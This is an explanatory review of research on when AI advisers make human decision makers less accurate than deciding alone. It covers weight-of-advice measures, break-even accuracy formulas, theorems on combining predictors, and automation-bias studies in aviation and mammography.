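# When an unreliable AI advisor leaves decision makers worse off than having none

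## What does it mean for advice to leave someone worse off?

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an answer but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a radiologist and a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms or taxes. Such systems make mistakes, and the people who consult them often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may end up further from the truth than they would have been without the system. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have long studied how people use automated aids and other people's opinions, including when an unreliable adviser becomes worse than none.

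Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a patient who may have been better off without the chatbot. A man in his sixties had spells of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure on his heart. His specialist called them harmless after-effects but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if they came back. When they did, he already suspected a stroke, but he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure, hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. ChatGPT replied that it was possible, that it usually passed, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain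 that can precede a full stroke. He recovered without lasting damage.

His own suspicion was close to the truth, and the chatbot's answer helped ease it. But nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. He wanted to avoid the hospital, and a doctor had already reassured him once. The answer was also more incomplete than false. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether such symptoms could mean a stroke, the response was to seek immediate medical attention.

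The case lacks a record of the person's judgement before the advice arrived, but an experiment can supply one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts on their own. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. One participant's chatbot argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations and for a false one in the fifth. The participant had answered the fifth question correctly before the conversation, but then gave up that answer.

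### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, makes the decision, and the advisor can only recommend. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies. In the usual laboratory procedure it describes, participants answer a set of questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then revise their answers. Most participants cannot choose whether to receive the advice. Researchers who study AI have adopted this design, with a machine as the advisor.

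Many of these experiments ask for a number. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* used photographs of jars of coins. Participants estimated the number of coins in each of 12 jars, then saw every jar again beside their own first estimate and a piece of advice, and estimated once more. From the three numbers researchers compute the weight of advice, for which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula:

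weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100 coins, receives the advice 160, and settles on 118. The person moved 18 of the 60 coins between the guess and the advice, so the weight is 18/60, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it outright. If the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

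The weight of advice measures how much advice influences an estimate, and that influence can make the estimate better or worse. If the jar holds 150 coins, moving from 100 to 118 cuts the person's error from 50 to 32. If it holds 90, the same move raises the error from 10 to 28. The weight is 0.3 in both cases. An average weight also hides differences between individuals. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits this objection to the psychologists Soll and Larrick. The average is 0.3 in a group where everyone moves three tenths of the way to the advice, and also in a group where seven people in ten ignore it and three adopt it completely. Badly wrong advice would harm everyone in the first group to some extent, but in the second it would harm only three people in ten, and more severely.

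For questions with a fixed set of options, researchers more often report how frequently people abandon their first answer for the adviser's. That measure, like the weight of advice, requires a first answer. But much everyday advice arrives before people have formed a view, as when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above its results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this situation in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Their participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some had no AI. Others could request an AI answer to each question or, in the last experiment, were shown one automatically.

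When participants see the advice before answering, researchers can't tell which of them the AI led away from a correct answer. The evidence is the difference between groups, which random assignment makes comparable. When participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can compare each person's answers before and after, but people seldom commit to an answer first outside the laboratory.

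### Worse than what?

A report that "humans with AI performed worse" can mean at least three things, depending on whether the researchers compared the advised person with the same person unaided, the AI alone, or the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for cases where the pair beats the unaided person, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it beats both the person and the AI alone.

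Comparing an advised person with the AI alone doesn't show whether the advice helped, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, a person working alone gets 70% of decisions right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the person advised by the AI gets 75%. The advised person is five points less accurate than the AI but five points more accurate than without advice. In the second, the person alone gets 85% right, the AI alone 80%, and the advised person 82%. A manager who compares the advised person only with the AI will correctly conclude that human oversight adds value, but may never notice that the AI has made the staff less accurate. The table sets these cases beside two real tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, both from a single experiment with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

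| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair against person alone | Pair against AI alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case 1 | 70% | 80% | 75% | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Invented case 2 | 85% | 80% | 82% | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

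In the hotel reviews row, people who received the advice were far more accurate than people without it. Someone could still cite the result as a failure of human-AI collaboration, because the pair did worse than the AI. The main finding of the 2024 review can be misread in the same way. Across its experiments, pairs did better on average than the humans alone, but worse than the better of the human and the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in their later synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, urge researchers to evaluate the combination against both baselines.

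The right comparison depends on the decision being made. An organisation that could hand a task entirely to an AI needs to know how a person working with the AI performs compared with the AI alone. When law, ethics or safety keeps a person in charge, or when someone is deciding whether to ask a chatbot, the alternative to advice is a person deciding unaided. The unaided baseline is the accuracy of the same people, or comparable people, on the same decisions without advice. Advice has left someone worse off only if their accuracy falls below that baseline.

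### Net harm and harm on wrong items

Whether advice leaves someone worse off than the unaided baseline depends on which decisions are counted. Net harm occurs when accuracy with the adviser falls below that baseline across all decisions. Harm on wrong items occurs when accuracy falls below the baseline on decisions where the AI is wrong, regardless of accuracy on the rest.

Adding numbers to the first invented case can show both. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no decisions and the AI is right on 80 of them.

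| | AI right (80 decisions) | AI wrong (20 decisions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Correct with advice | 70 | 5 | 75 |

On the 20 decisions where the AI errs, its advice reduces the person's correct answers from 12 to 5, which is severe harm on wrong items. On the other 80, the advice adds 12 correct answers, so the person gains five overall. If it had added only 4, the same harm on the 20 decisions would have lowered the person's total to 67, which is net harm as well.

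Something close to this happened in the first of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the participant's own answer. Of the participants who had started with the correct answer, 82% switched to the false one, and of those who had started with the wrong answer, 76% switched to the true one. The gains nearly cancelled the losses, and accuracy over the whole group fell from 51% to 47%. A four-point drop in a group of about 120 people is weak evidence of net harm, and Jones and colleagues conclude only that the conversations did not make participants more accurate on that question.

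Many studies of AI advice do not measure either kind of harm, because they compare only people who receive correct advice with people who receive incorrect advice. Without its first row, the table above would show only that people are right on 70 of 80 decisions (88%) when the AI is right, and on 5 of 20 (25%) when it is wrong. That gap alone does not show that wrong advice does harm, because the decisions the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. If unaided people would also have been right on only 5 of those 20, the wrong advice did no harm.

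If some participants see correct advice and others see incorrect advice on the same questions, differences in question difficulty can't explain a gap in their scores, so the gap shows that the advice affected their answers. It doesn't show whether the correct advice helped or the incorrect advice hurt. Suppose participants score 88% with correct advice and 25% with incorrect advice. If they would have scored 88% unaided, the incorrect advice lowered scores and the correct advice made no difference. If they would have scored 25% unaided, the correct advice raised scores and the incorrect advice made no difference. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without an unaided baseline.

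Marcoccia and colleagues did include an unaided group, and their results show harm on questions the AI got wrong. In their second study, among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 28% of questions correctly and those with it answered 10%. The researchers wanted to see whether people defer to an answer when deferring cannot be sensible, so they chose film details so minor that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The AI therefore had almost no chance to help. When the researchers tried the questions on more capable models, including GPT-5.5, those models were frequently right on all but the hardest. The fall from 28% to 10% therefore shows what happens on questions where an adviser fails, and is weak evidence about the overall effect across a day's ordinary questions.

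### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects the two to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, while trust is an attitude and only one influence on behaviour. A person may doubt a system and follow it anyway to save time.

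Counting every agreement with a wrong AI answer as overreliance gives too high a total. In the 100 decisions above, the advised person gives the AI's wrong answer 15 times out of 20, which would count as 15 cases of overreliance. Without advice, the same person would have given that wrong answer 8 times, so the advice accounts for 7 additional errors. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that agreement with an AI does not distinguish a person who relied on it from one who already thought the same. The person also underrelies on the AI, rejecting 10 of its 80 correct recommendations, which is partly why the pair is less accurate than the AI alone.

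Overreliance on a given item does not show that the person reasoned badly. Anyone who follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time will accept some wrong advice, but following it may still be wise if checking takes a lot of work and the alternative is a guess.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction without looking in a dictionary, and errors of omission, such as missing a misspelling because the program did not underline it. Errors of omission matter here because they involve no bad recommendation. The person assumes that nothing is wrong because the machine did not flag a problem.

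### What a sound test needs

To show that an adviser leaves people worse off, a study needs people who decide without it, either in a separate group or in an earlier phase. A separate group is safer when participants are unsure, because unsure people change their minds even without advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question, and the researchers calculated from the confidence ratings that about 40% would have switched by chance. Some of the correct answers participants gave up were probably lucky guesses.

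The study also needs questions whose right answers the researchers know. Physics puzzles and questions about film details have right answers, and a diagnosis may be confirmed or ruled out once the scans come back. Most questions about a career or a marriage have no right answer, so researchers can't measure the accuracy of a chatbot's advice about them, although people can still come to regret following it.

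Finally, the AI's error rate must be close to what people meet in practice, or the study must report it so that readers can adjust for it. Experimenters often raise the rate on purpose, because studying the failures of an adviser that errs once in fifty questions would take thousands of participants. Jones and colleagues had the AI err in none, half or all of the first four conversations. Readers who know the rate can use the harm per wrong answer and the help per right answer to work out what the same people would gain or lose from an adviser that errs less often, which they cannot do if a study reports only the overall result.

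## How can extra information lower accuracy, and how unreliable must the adviser be?

Free information provably never lowers the expected performance of a person who reasons perfectly, because that person can ignore an adviser they doubt and answer as before. So when people do worse with advice than without it, either they are misusing the advice or receiving it has changed something else, such as how hard they look at the problem themselves. How unreliable the adviser must be before this happens depends on a few quantities, most of which researchers can measure.

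### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose a doctor's own examination leaves a 70% chance that a patient has an infection, and the doctor must answer yes or no. Answering yes will be right for 70% of such patients. An AI then gives an answer that is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient is infected. If the AI answers yes, the chance of infection rises to about 90%. If it answers no, the chance drops to 37%, and the doctor should switch to no. A doctor who follows the AI's answer is right for 80% of these patients.

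If the AI is instead right only 60% of the time, a no from it lowers the chance of infection to 61%, which is still above one half. A doctor who knows how weak the AI is will keep answering yes and stay at 70% accuracy, so the advice neither helps nor hurts. A doctor who always followed the AI would drop to 60%.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short general proof that a person who makes the best use of advice can't do worse on average than without it. Without advice, the person has to pick the one option that does best averaged over everything the adviser might have said. With advice, the person can pick the best option for each thing the adviser might say, and the original option is always still available.

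Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defines one source of information as at least as informative as another if, for any decision, every expected loss a person could achieve with the second is also achievable with the first. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, explains that this holds if "garbling" the first source, which means scrambling its output with noise unrelated to the truth, can reproduce the second. Discarding the AI's answer is an extreme garbling that leaves a person with only their own observations. Those observations plus the AI's answer are therefore at least as informative as the observations alone, however poor the AI.

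The theorem is about average accuracy, so advice can still make individual decisions worse. The doctor who rightly follows the AI that is 80% accurate will be wrong about every patient the AI gets wrong, but would have been right about 70% of those patients without it. Perfect reasoning therefore rules out net harm, but not severe harm in the cases the AI gets wrong.

The principle also makes the demanding assumption that the reasoner knows how accurate the adviser is and how the adviser's errors relate to his or her own. It also assumes that the information is free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the standard view that apparent exceptions to the principle involve a hidden cost of learning.

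Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn the idea into an equation. For squared error and several similar measures of loss, they show that

effect of advice = gain an ideal user would get − penalty for using the advice imperfectly

The first term, the gain, is never negative. The adviser does net harm when the penalty is larger than the gain. If the adviser tells people little they don't already know, the gain is small, so even a small penalty can exceed it.

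### Yes-or-no decisions

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a simple model of questions with two possible answers to compare AI advice with a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements. The model also shows when advice is worse than none. A person first forms an answer, which is right with probability h. The AI's answer is right with probability q, and the person and the AI err independently. If they agree, the person keeps the answer. If they disagree, exactly one is right, because there are only two options. The person then switches to the AI's answer with probability R when the AI is right and F when it is wrong.

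Advice can change the person's accuracy in two ways. With probability (1−h)q the person is wrong and the AI right, and accepting the advice gains a correct answer. With probability h(1−q) the person is right and the AI wrong, and accepting it loses one. So

change in accuracy = (1−h)qR − h(1−q)F

If people can't tell good advice from bad, R equals F and the expression simplifies to R(q−h). They lose accuracy exactly when the AI is less accurate than they are. Their general willingness to accept advice, R, affects only the size of the loss. Someone who is right 80% of the time loses five percentage points if they accept half of the advice that contradicts their own answer from an AI that is right 70% of the time, and ten points if they accept all of it.

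People who discriminate, so that R is greater than F, can profit even from an adviser worse than themselves. The break-even accuracy is the q at which the gains and losses cancel:

q / (1−q) = h / (1−h) × F / R

The left side is the odds that the AI is correct, and the first term on the right side is the odds that the person is correct. Someone who accepts correct advice twice as often as wrong advice can use an adviser whose odds of being correct are half their own.

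Realistic values for R and F come from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, which cover over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, it disagreed with the person and was right. People accepted its answer in 34% of those cases, which raised their accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. In another 13% of cases, it disagreed and was wrong. People accepted its answer in 20% of those, which lowered their accuracy by 2.6 points. The net gain was about 4.5 points.

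The table applies those two acceptance rates to people of different ability.

| Person's accuracy alone | Break-even accuracy, if the person accepts 34% of correct and 20% of wrong advice | Break-even accuracy, if the person can't discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 50% |
| 60% | 47% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 92% | 95% |

An AI that is right 75% of the time would help the person in the third row and harm the expert in the fifth, though both treat its advice the same way, because the expert has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. An expert who is right 95% of the time and is this weak at telling good advice from bad can tolerate an adviser only about three points less accurate than they are.

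Two of the pooled datasets are close to opposite ends of the range. In one, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time alone, and the AI was right 84% of the time. At the pooled acceptance rates, the formula predicts that this slightly less accurate adviser would raise people's accuracy by about half a point, while accepting every answer would lower it by four points. In the other dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The same acceptance rates would add about 13 points, and accepting every answer would add 36.

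#### How far to trust these figures

The break-even figures are rough. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance rates from differences between groups. Their accuracy estimates suggest a smaller benefit than 4.5 points. Advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong, a net gain of about 3 points with an AI that is right 77% of the time. By either estimate, advice improved accuracy overall, even though it lowered accuracy on items the AI got wrong.

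Accuracy figures like these offer a second way to calculate the break-even point, even when a study doesn't report who changed their mind. If advice raises accuracy by G points when the AI is right and lowers it by L points when the AI is wrong, the two effects cancel when the AI's accuracy is L/(G+L). In the first invented case above, G is 15 and L is 35, so the break-even accuracy is 35/50, or 70%. For the pooled data, this method gives 49%, while the acceptance formula gives 57% for a person who is right 69% of the time, roughly the average in those data. Because two reasonable methods differ by eight points, all of these break-even figures are best treated as approximate.

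A larger uncertainty is whether other people, with other advisers, would discriminate as well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With one interface they followed 68% of its correct advice and 56% of its wrong advice. With another they followed 77% and 65%. The second interface made people more compliant without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. (These rates include trials where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they don't fit the formula, which needs acceptance rates for disagreements only.)

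The experiment by Jones and colleagues supplies such rates, because on the fifth question the chatbot always disagreed with the participant. R was 76% and F was 82%, so the break-even accuracy is just above the participants' own. But many of these unsure participants would have switched answers without the chatbot, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for a doctor who sees a one-word recommendation.

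#### When ignoring advice is the mistake

People in the pooled data mostly stuck to their first answers, which kept the harm small but also limited the benefit. Had they accepted every recommendation that differed from their own answer, they would have gained 21 points and lost 13, for a net gain of 8 instead of 4.5.

Berger and colleagues separate the two reasons for this using signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. In this theory, d′ measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, with zero meaning that they can't, and response bias measures how willing they are to accept advice at all. Accepting 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, which is poor, and a strong reluctance to accept advice. The model predicts that if the same people became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging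 it, they would accept about 59% of correct advice and 41% of wrong advice. They would then gain more from the AI in these datasets, but the break-even accuracy for someone who is right 70% of the time alone would rise from 58% to 62%. Encouraging people to trust an AI more therefore helps them when it is more accurate than they are, but leaves them less protected from its errors when it isn't.

### Numerical estimates

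When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partway instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Someone who guesses 100 coins and hears 160 from an adviser can answer 118. This changes the calculation of how unreliable the adviser must be to lower accuracy.

Suppose a person's errors average out to zero, with variance s², and so do the adviser's, with variance a². The square root of the variance is roughly the size of a typical error. If the two err independently and the person gives the advice weight w, the final estimate has error variance

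(1−w)²s² + w²a²

Advice harms when this is larger than s², the variance without advice. Subtracting s² from both sides and dividing by w leaves w(s² + a²) > 2s², so the condition for harm is

w > 2s² / (s² + a²)

The best weight is s²/(s²+a²), half of that limit. People can therefore give an adviser up to twice the best weight before they would be better off without it.

| Adviser's typical error, compared with one's own | Best weight | Weight above which advice harms |
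|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 times | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 times | 0.04 | 0.08 |

An adviser whose errors are no larger than one's own can't do net harm at any weight up to 1. One whose typical error is 1.5 times one's own does net harm only at a weight above 0.62. Mediocre advice is often harmless because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when people average. But if the adviser's typical error is three times one's own, any weight above 0.2 does harm, and a weight of 0.3, like that of the person who went from 100 coins to 118, raises the average squared error by 30%.

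Only people who compromise between their own estimate and the advice get this protection. If everyone in a group moves three tenths of the way to the advice, harm begins when the adviser's typical error is about 2.4 times a person's own. If three people in ten adopt the advice and the rest ignore it, harm begins as soon as the adviser is any worse than the people it advises, because nobody averages the two estimates and so no errors cancel. This is also the break-even point for a yes-or-no decision without discrimination. A researcher who knows only the average weight, 0.3 in both groups, can't tell which limit applies.

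The condition also covers an adviser whose guesses are consistently too high or too low, as long as the person's own guesses are not. a² is then the adviser's average squared error, which includes this bias. An AI that guesses 40 coins too high on average has a larger error than its scatter alone would suggest, so it deserves less weight.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Shared errors

Both formulas assume that the person and the AI err independently. Often they don't, since they may be looking at the same blurred X-ray, or the AI may have learned from people who share the person's misconceptions.

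In yes-or-no decisions, if the person and the AI are both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, by an amount c, each kind of disagreement becomes rarer by c. The change in accuracy then falls by c(R−F), because people who can tell good advice from bad have fewer disagreements to benefit from. In the pooled data, people and AI were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. At the pooled acceptance rates, this overlap reduces the change in accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. It has no effect for people who can't tell good advice from bad, because for them R = F.

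Shared errors matter more for estimates. Amin and colleagues model the person and the AI as each averaging a set of clues, some of which both have seen. Suppose the person has averaged 40 clues and the AI 10, all equally good. If all the clues are different, giving the AI a weight of one fifth is the same as averaging 50 clues, and the person's squared error falls by 20%. If the person has already seen all 10 of the AI's clues, the same weight counts those 10 twice, and squared error rises by 12%. At that weight, the AI's advice makes the person less accurate once they share at least 7 of the AI's 10 clues, even though the others are new and useful.

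This mistake, treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence, is called correlation neglect. People who make it take the AI's agreement as confirmation, though it partly reflects evidence they already had. Amin and colleagues find that even these people gain from advice when the overlap in evidence is small. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI harms them and a strong one helps. When it is heavy, showing them the advice is never the best option. It is better to let the person decide alone or, once the AI is good enough, to let the AI decide alone.

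Radiologists seem to make the mistake in practice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The researchers attribute this partly to radiologists treating the predictions as independent of what they already knew. But the radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, so their problem wasn't simply that they deferred to the AI.

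#### More than two options

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged. The formula still works if the person chooses only between their own answer and the AI's, but F must then be the rate at which people who were initially right accept wrong advice.

Suppose 100 people receive wrong advice that contradicts their own answers. Sixty of them had the right answer, and 10 of those accept the advice. The other 40 had a different wrong answer, and 20 of those accept it. The overall acceptance rate is 30%, but only people who started with the right answer can lose accuracy by accepting wrong advice, and their rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. Using 30% in the formula would make the adviser look far more harmful than it was. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a disagreement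 can lead someone to drop both answers and think of a third.

#### Advice that stops people forming a judgement

The acceptance model assumes that h, the accuracy of a person's own first answers, is the same with or without the AI, but people who expect an answer from a machine may not try as hard for their own. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 77% of the time, and the person accepts advice at the pooled rates. If the person works as hard as before, accuracy rises to about 75%. If the person's first answers slip to 60% because the AI is there, accuracy with advice is only 68%, which is lower than the person would achieve alone, even though the AI is more accurate than the person and the person handles disagreements the same way. When people see the AI's answer before forming any view, as in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, there may be no first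 answer to accept or reject.

Putting in less effort can be rational. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study an ideal reasoner who gets advice and then chooses how much effort to spend on finding out more. In their example, treatment does a little good to 30% of patients (worth 1), a lot of harm to 60% (worth −3), and a lot of good to the 10% who are severely ill (worth 3).

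Without an AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and the treatment decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. The AI identifies the severely ill without error, and the doctor treats them. Of the remaining patients, a third would benefit slightly from treatment and two thirds would suffer badly. Treating this group looks so unpromising that further tests aren't worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before, because patients who would have benefited slightly go untreated. Patients are therefore worse off on average, but the doctor is better off, since the value after subtracting the effort of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

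Chen and colleagues prove that wherever AI advice can do this kind of damage, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Decisions get worse at first because the advice discourages people from checking for themselves before it is good enough to replace their checking.

They also prove that the damage can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world. It also can't happen when the task is to pick the right label and every correct label is worth the same, at least under the standard mathematical measure of how much effort attention takes. Accuracy scores weigh all labels equally in this way. So when advice lowers overall accuracy in an experiment, a sensible saving of effort is not enough to explain it within this model. The participants probably misjudged the AI or misused what it told them.

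### Why no fixed rule is safe

Choosing a sensible rule in advance, such as averaging the person's probability with the AI's or siding with whichever is more confident, may not prevent this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost every such rule sometimes does worse than the less accurate of the two.

Two correct probabilities aren't enough to work out the combined probability. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their false alarms are independent, two alarms mean an 83% chance. But if the same harmless shadow on a scan sets off both of them every time, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

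The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two calibrated predictors. If a predictor is calibrated, then exactly 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% turn out to be yes, and likewise for every other probability. A rule takes the two predictors' probabilities and returns an answer, which is always the same for the same pair. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, on every set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the weaker predictor. They prove that a reliable rule must always defer to the same predictor, except when a prediction is made with complete certainty.

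Their proof shows how to build a set of cases that defeats any other rule. The table, constructed by their method, defeats averaging.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Healthy | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| 3 | Ill | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 28 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 7 | Healthy | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| 3 | Ill | 100% | 30% | 65% |
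| 28 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 10 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 3 of them are, and gives 35 patients an 80% chance, and 28 of them are. The same holds for the AI. If each answers yes above 50% and no below, each is right about 66 of the 76 patients, or 87%. The average of their two estimates is above 50% for every patient, so a person who averages them declares all 76 ill and is right about 62, or 82%. Siding with the more confident of the two gives the same answers. Combining two good sources in a way that most people would call prudent is therefore less accurate here than relying on either one alone.

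Anyone who could study the table would see that a 30% paired with an 80% always means a healthy patient. Blackwell's ideal reasoner knows such patterns, so the two theorems don't conflict. A doctor who knows only that both parties are calibrated can't see these patterns, and a rule designed around this one would fail on some other set of patients.

The theorem guarantees that a bad set of cases exists for each rule, but it does not show how often such cases arise in a clinic. Peng and colleagues note that combining works when errors are independent, as when jurors vote without conferring, or when people have records of how the two parties performed on the same cases and can learn which one to believe in which cases. They also note that combining is safer for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers, because under squared error an average of two predictions is never worse than the worse of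 them. It is not known whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

The exception for certainty suggests an arrangement that is safe without such records: one party makes every decision, and a second steps in only when it is completely sure the first is wrong. A calibrated predictor is never wrong when it is completely sure, so if the second party is calibrated, its corrections are right whatever the first party knows. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the cases in which the two disagree may be exactly the 5% in which the second party is wrong.

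## Have wrong machine suggestions made professionals worse than working alone?

When a machine's suggestion is wrong, professionals who see it often do worse than they would alone. There is much less evidence that they do worse across all their decisions. Several well-known studies can't test either claim because nobody in them worked without the machine.

### Automated aids in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of pilots' monitoring. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, and the rest had only their instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better. Those with it made errors of omission when it failed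 to flag an event, and errors of commission when its recommendation contradicted their other instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rates were far lower than those of students who had only the instruments.

The instruments in this simulator were always right, so a student who kept watching them didn't need the computer. In a real cockpit or clinic, people working without a computer's advice rarely have a perfect source to rely on.

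The participants were also students, whereas Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Holding some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later look at the data and doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. All the pilots had the automation, so the study can't show whether any of them would have flown better without it.

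Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled earlier experiments to estimate how unreliable an alerting aid can be before it is worse than none. People with an aid and people without one performed equally well when about 70% of the aid's diagnoses were correct. Below that, the aid tended to lower performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on their work, places the threshold at about 75% and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

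Such a figure is an average over particular tasks and people, and the break-even point is higher for people who are more accurate on their own. Reliability alone also doesn't fully describe an aid. An aid that misses a quarter of faults and raises a false alarm in a quarter of normal situations is 75% reliable. But if only two situations in a hundred involve a fault, an aid that never sounds an alarm is useless even though it is 98% reliable. How much people depend on an aid also varies with how obvious its errors are.

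### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the steepest falls in accuracy in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step but isn't a diagnosis (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). They saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

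| Experience | Radiologists | Average time spent reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study did not test radiologists without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The figures near 80% are for radiologists given correct advice, and accuracy could have fallen partly because the 12 mammograms were harder. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because a hard image alone would not push people towards the machine's suggestion, and inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly more than the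 others did. The experiment is good evidence that the suggestions swayed radiologists, but it can't show how far below their unaided accuracy they fell.

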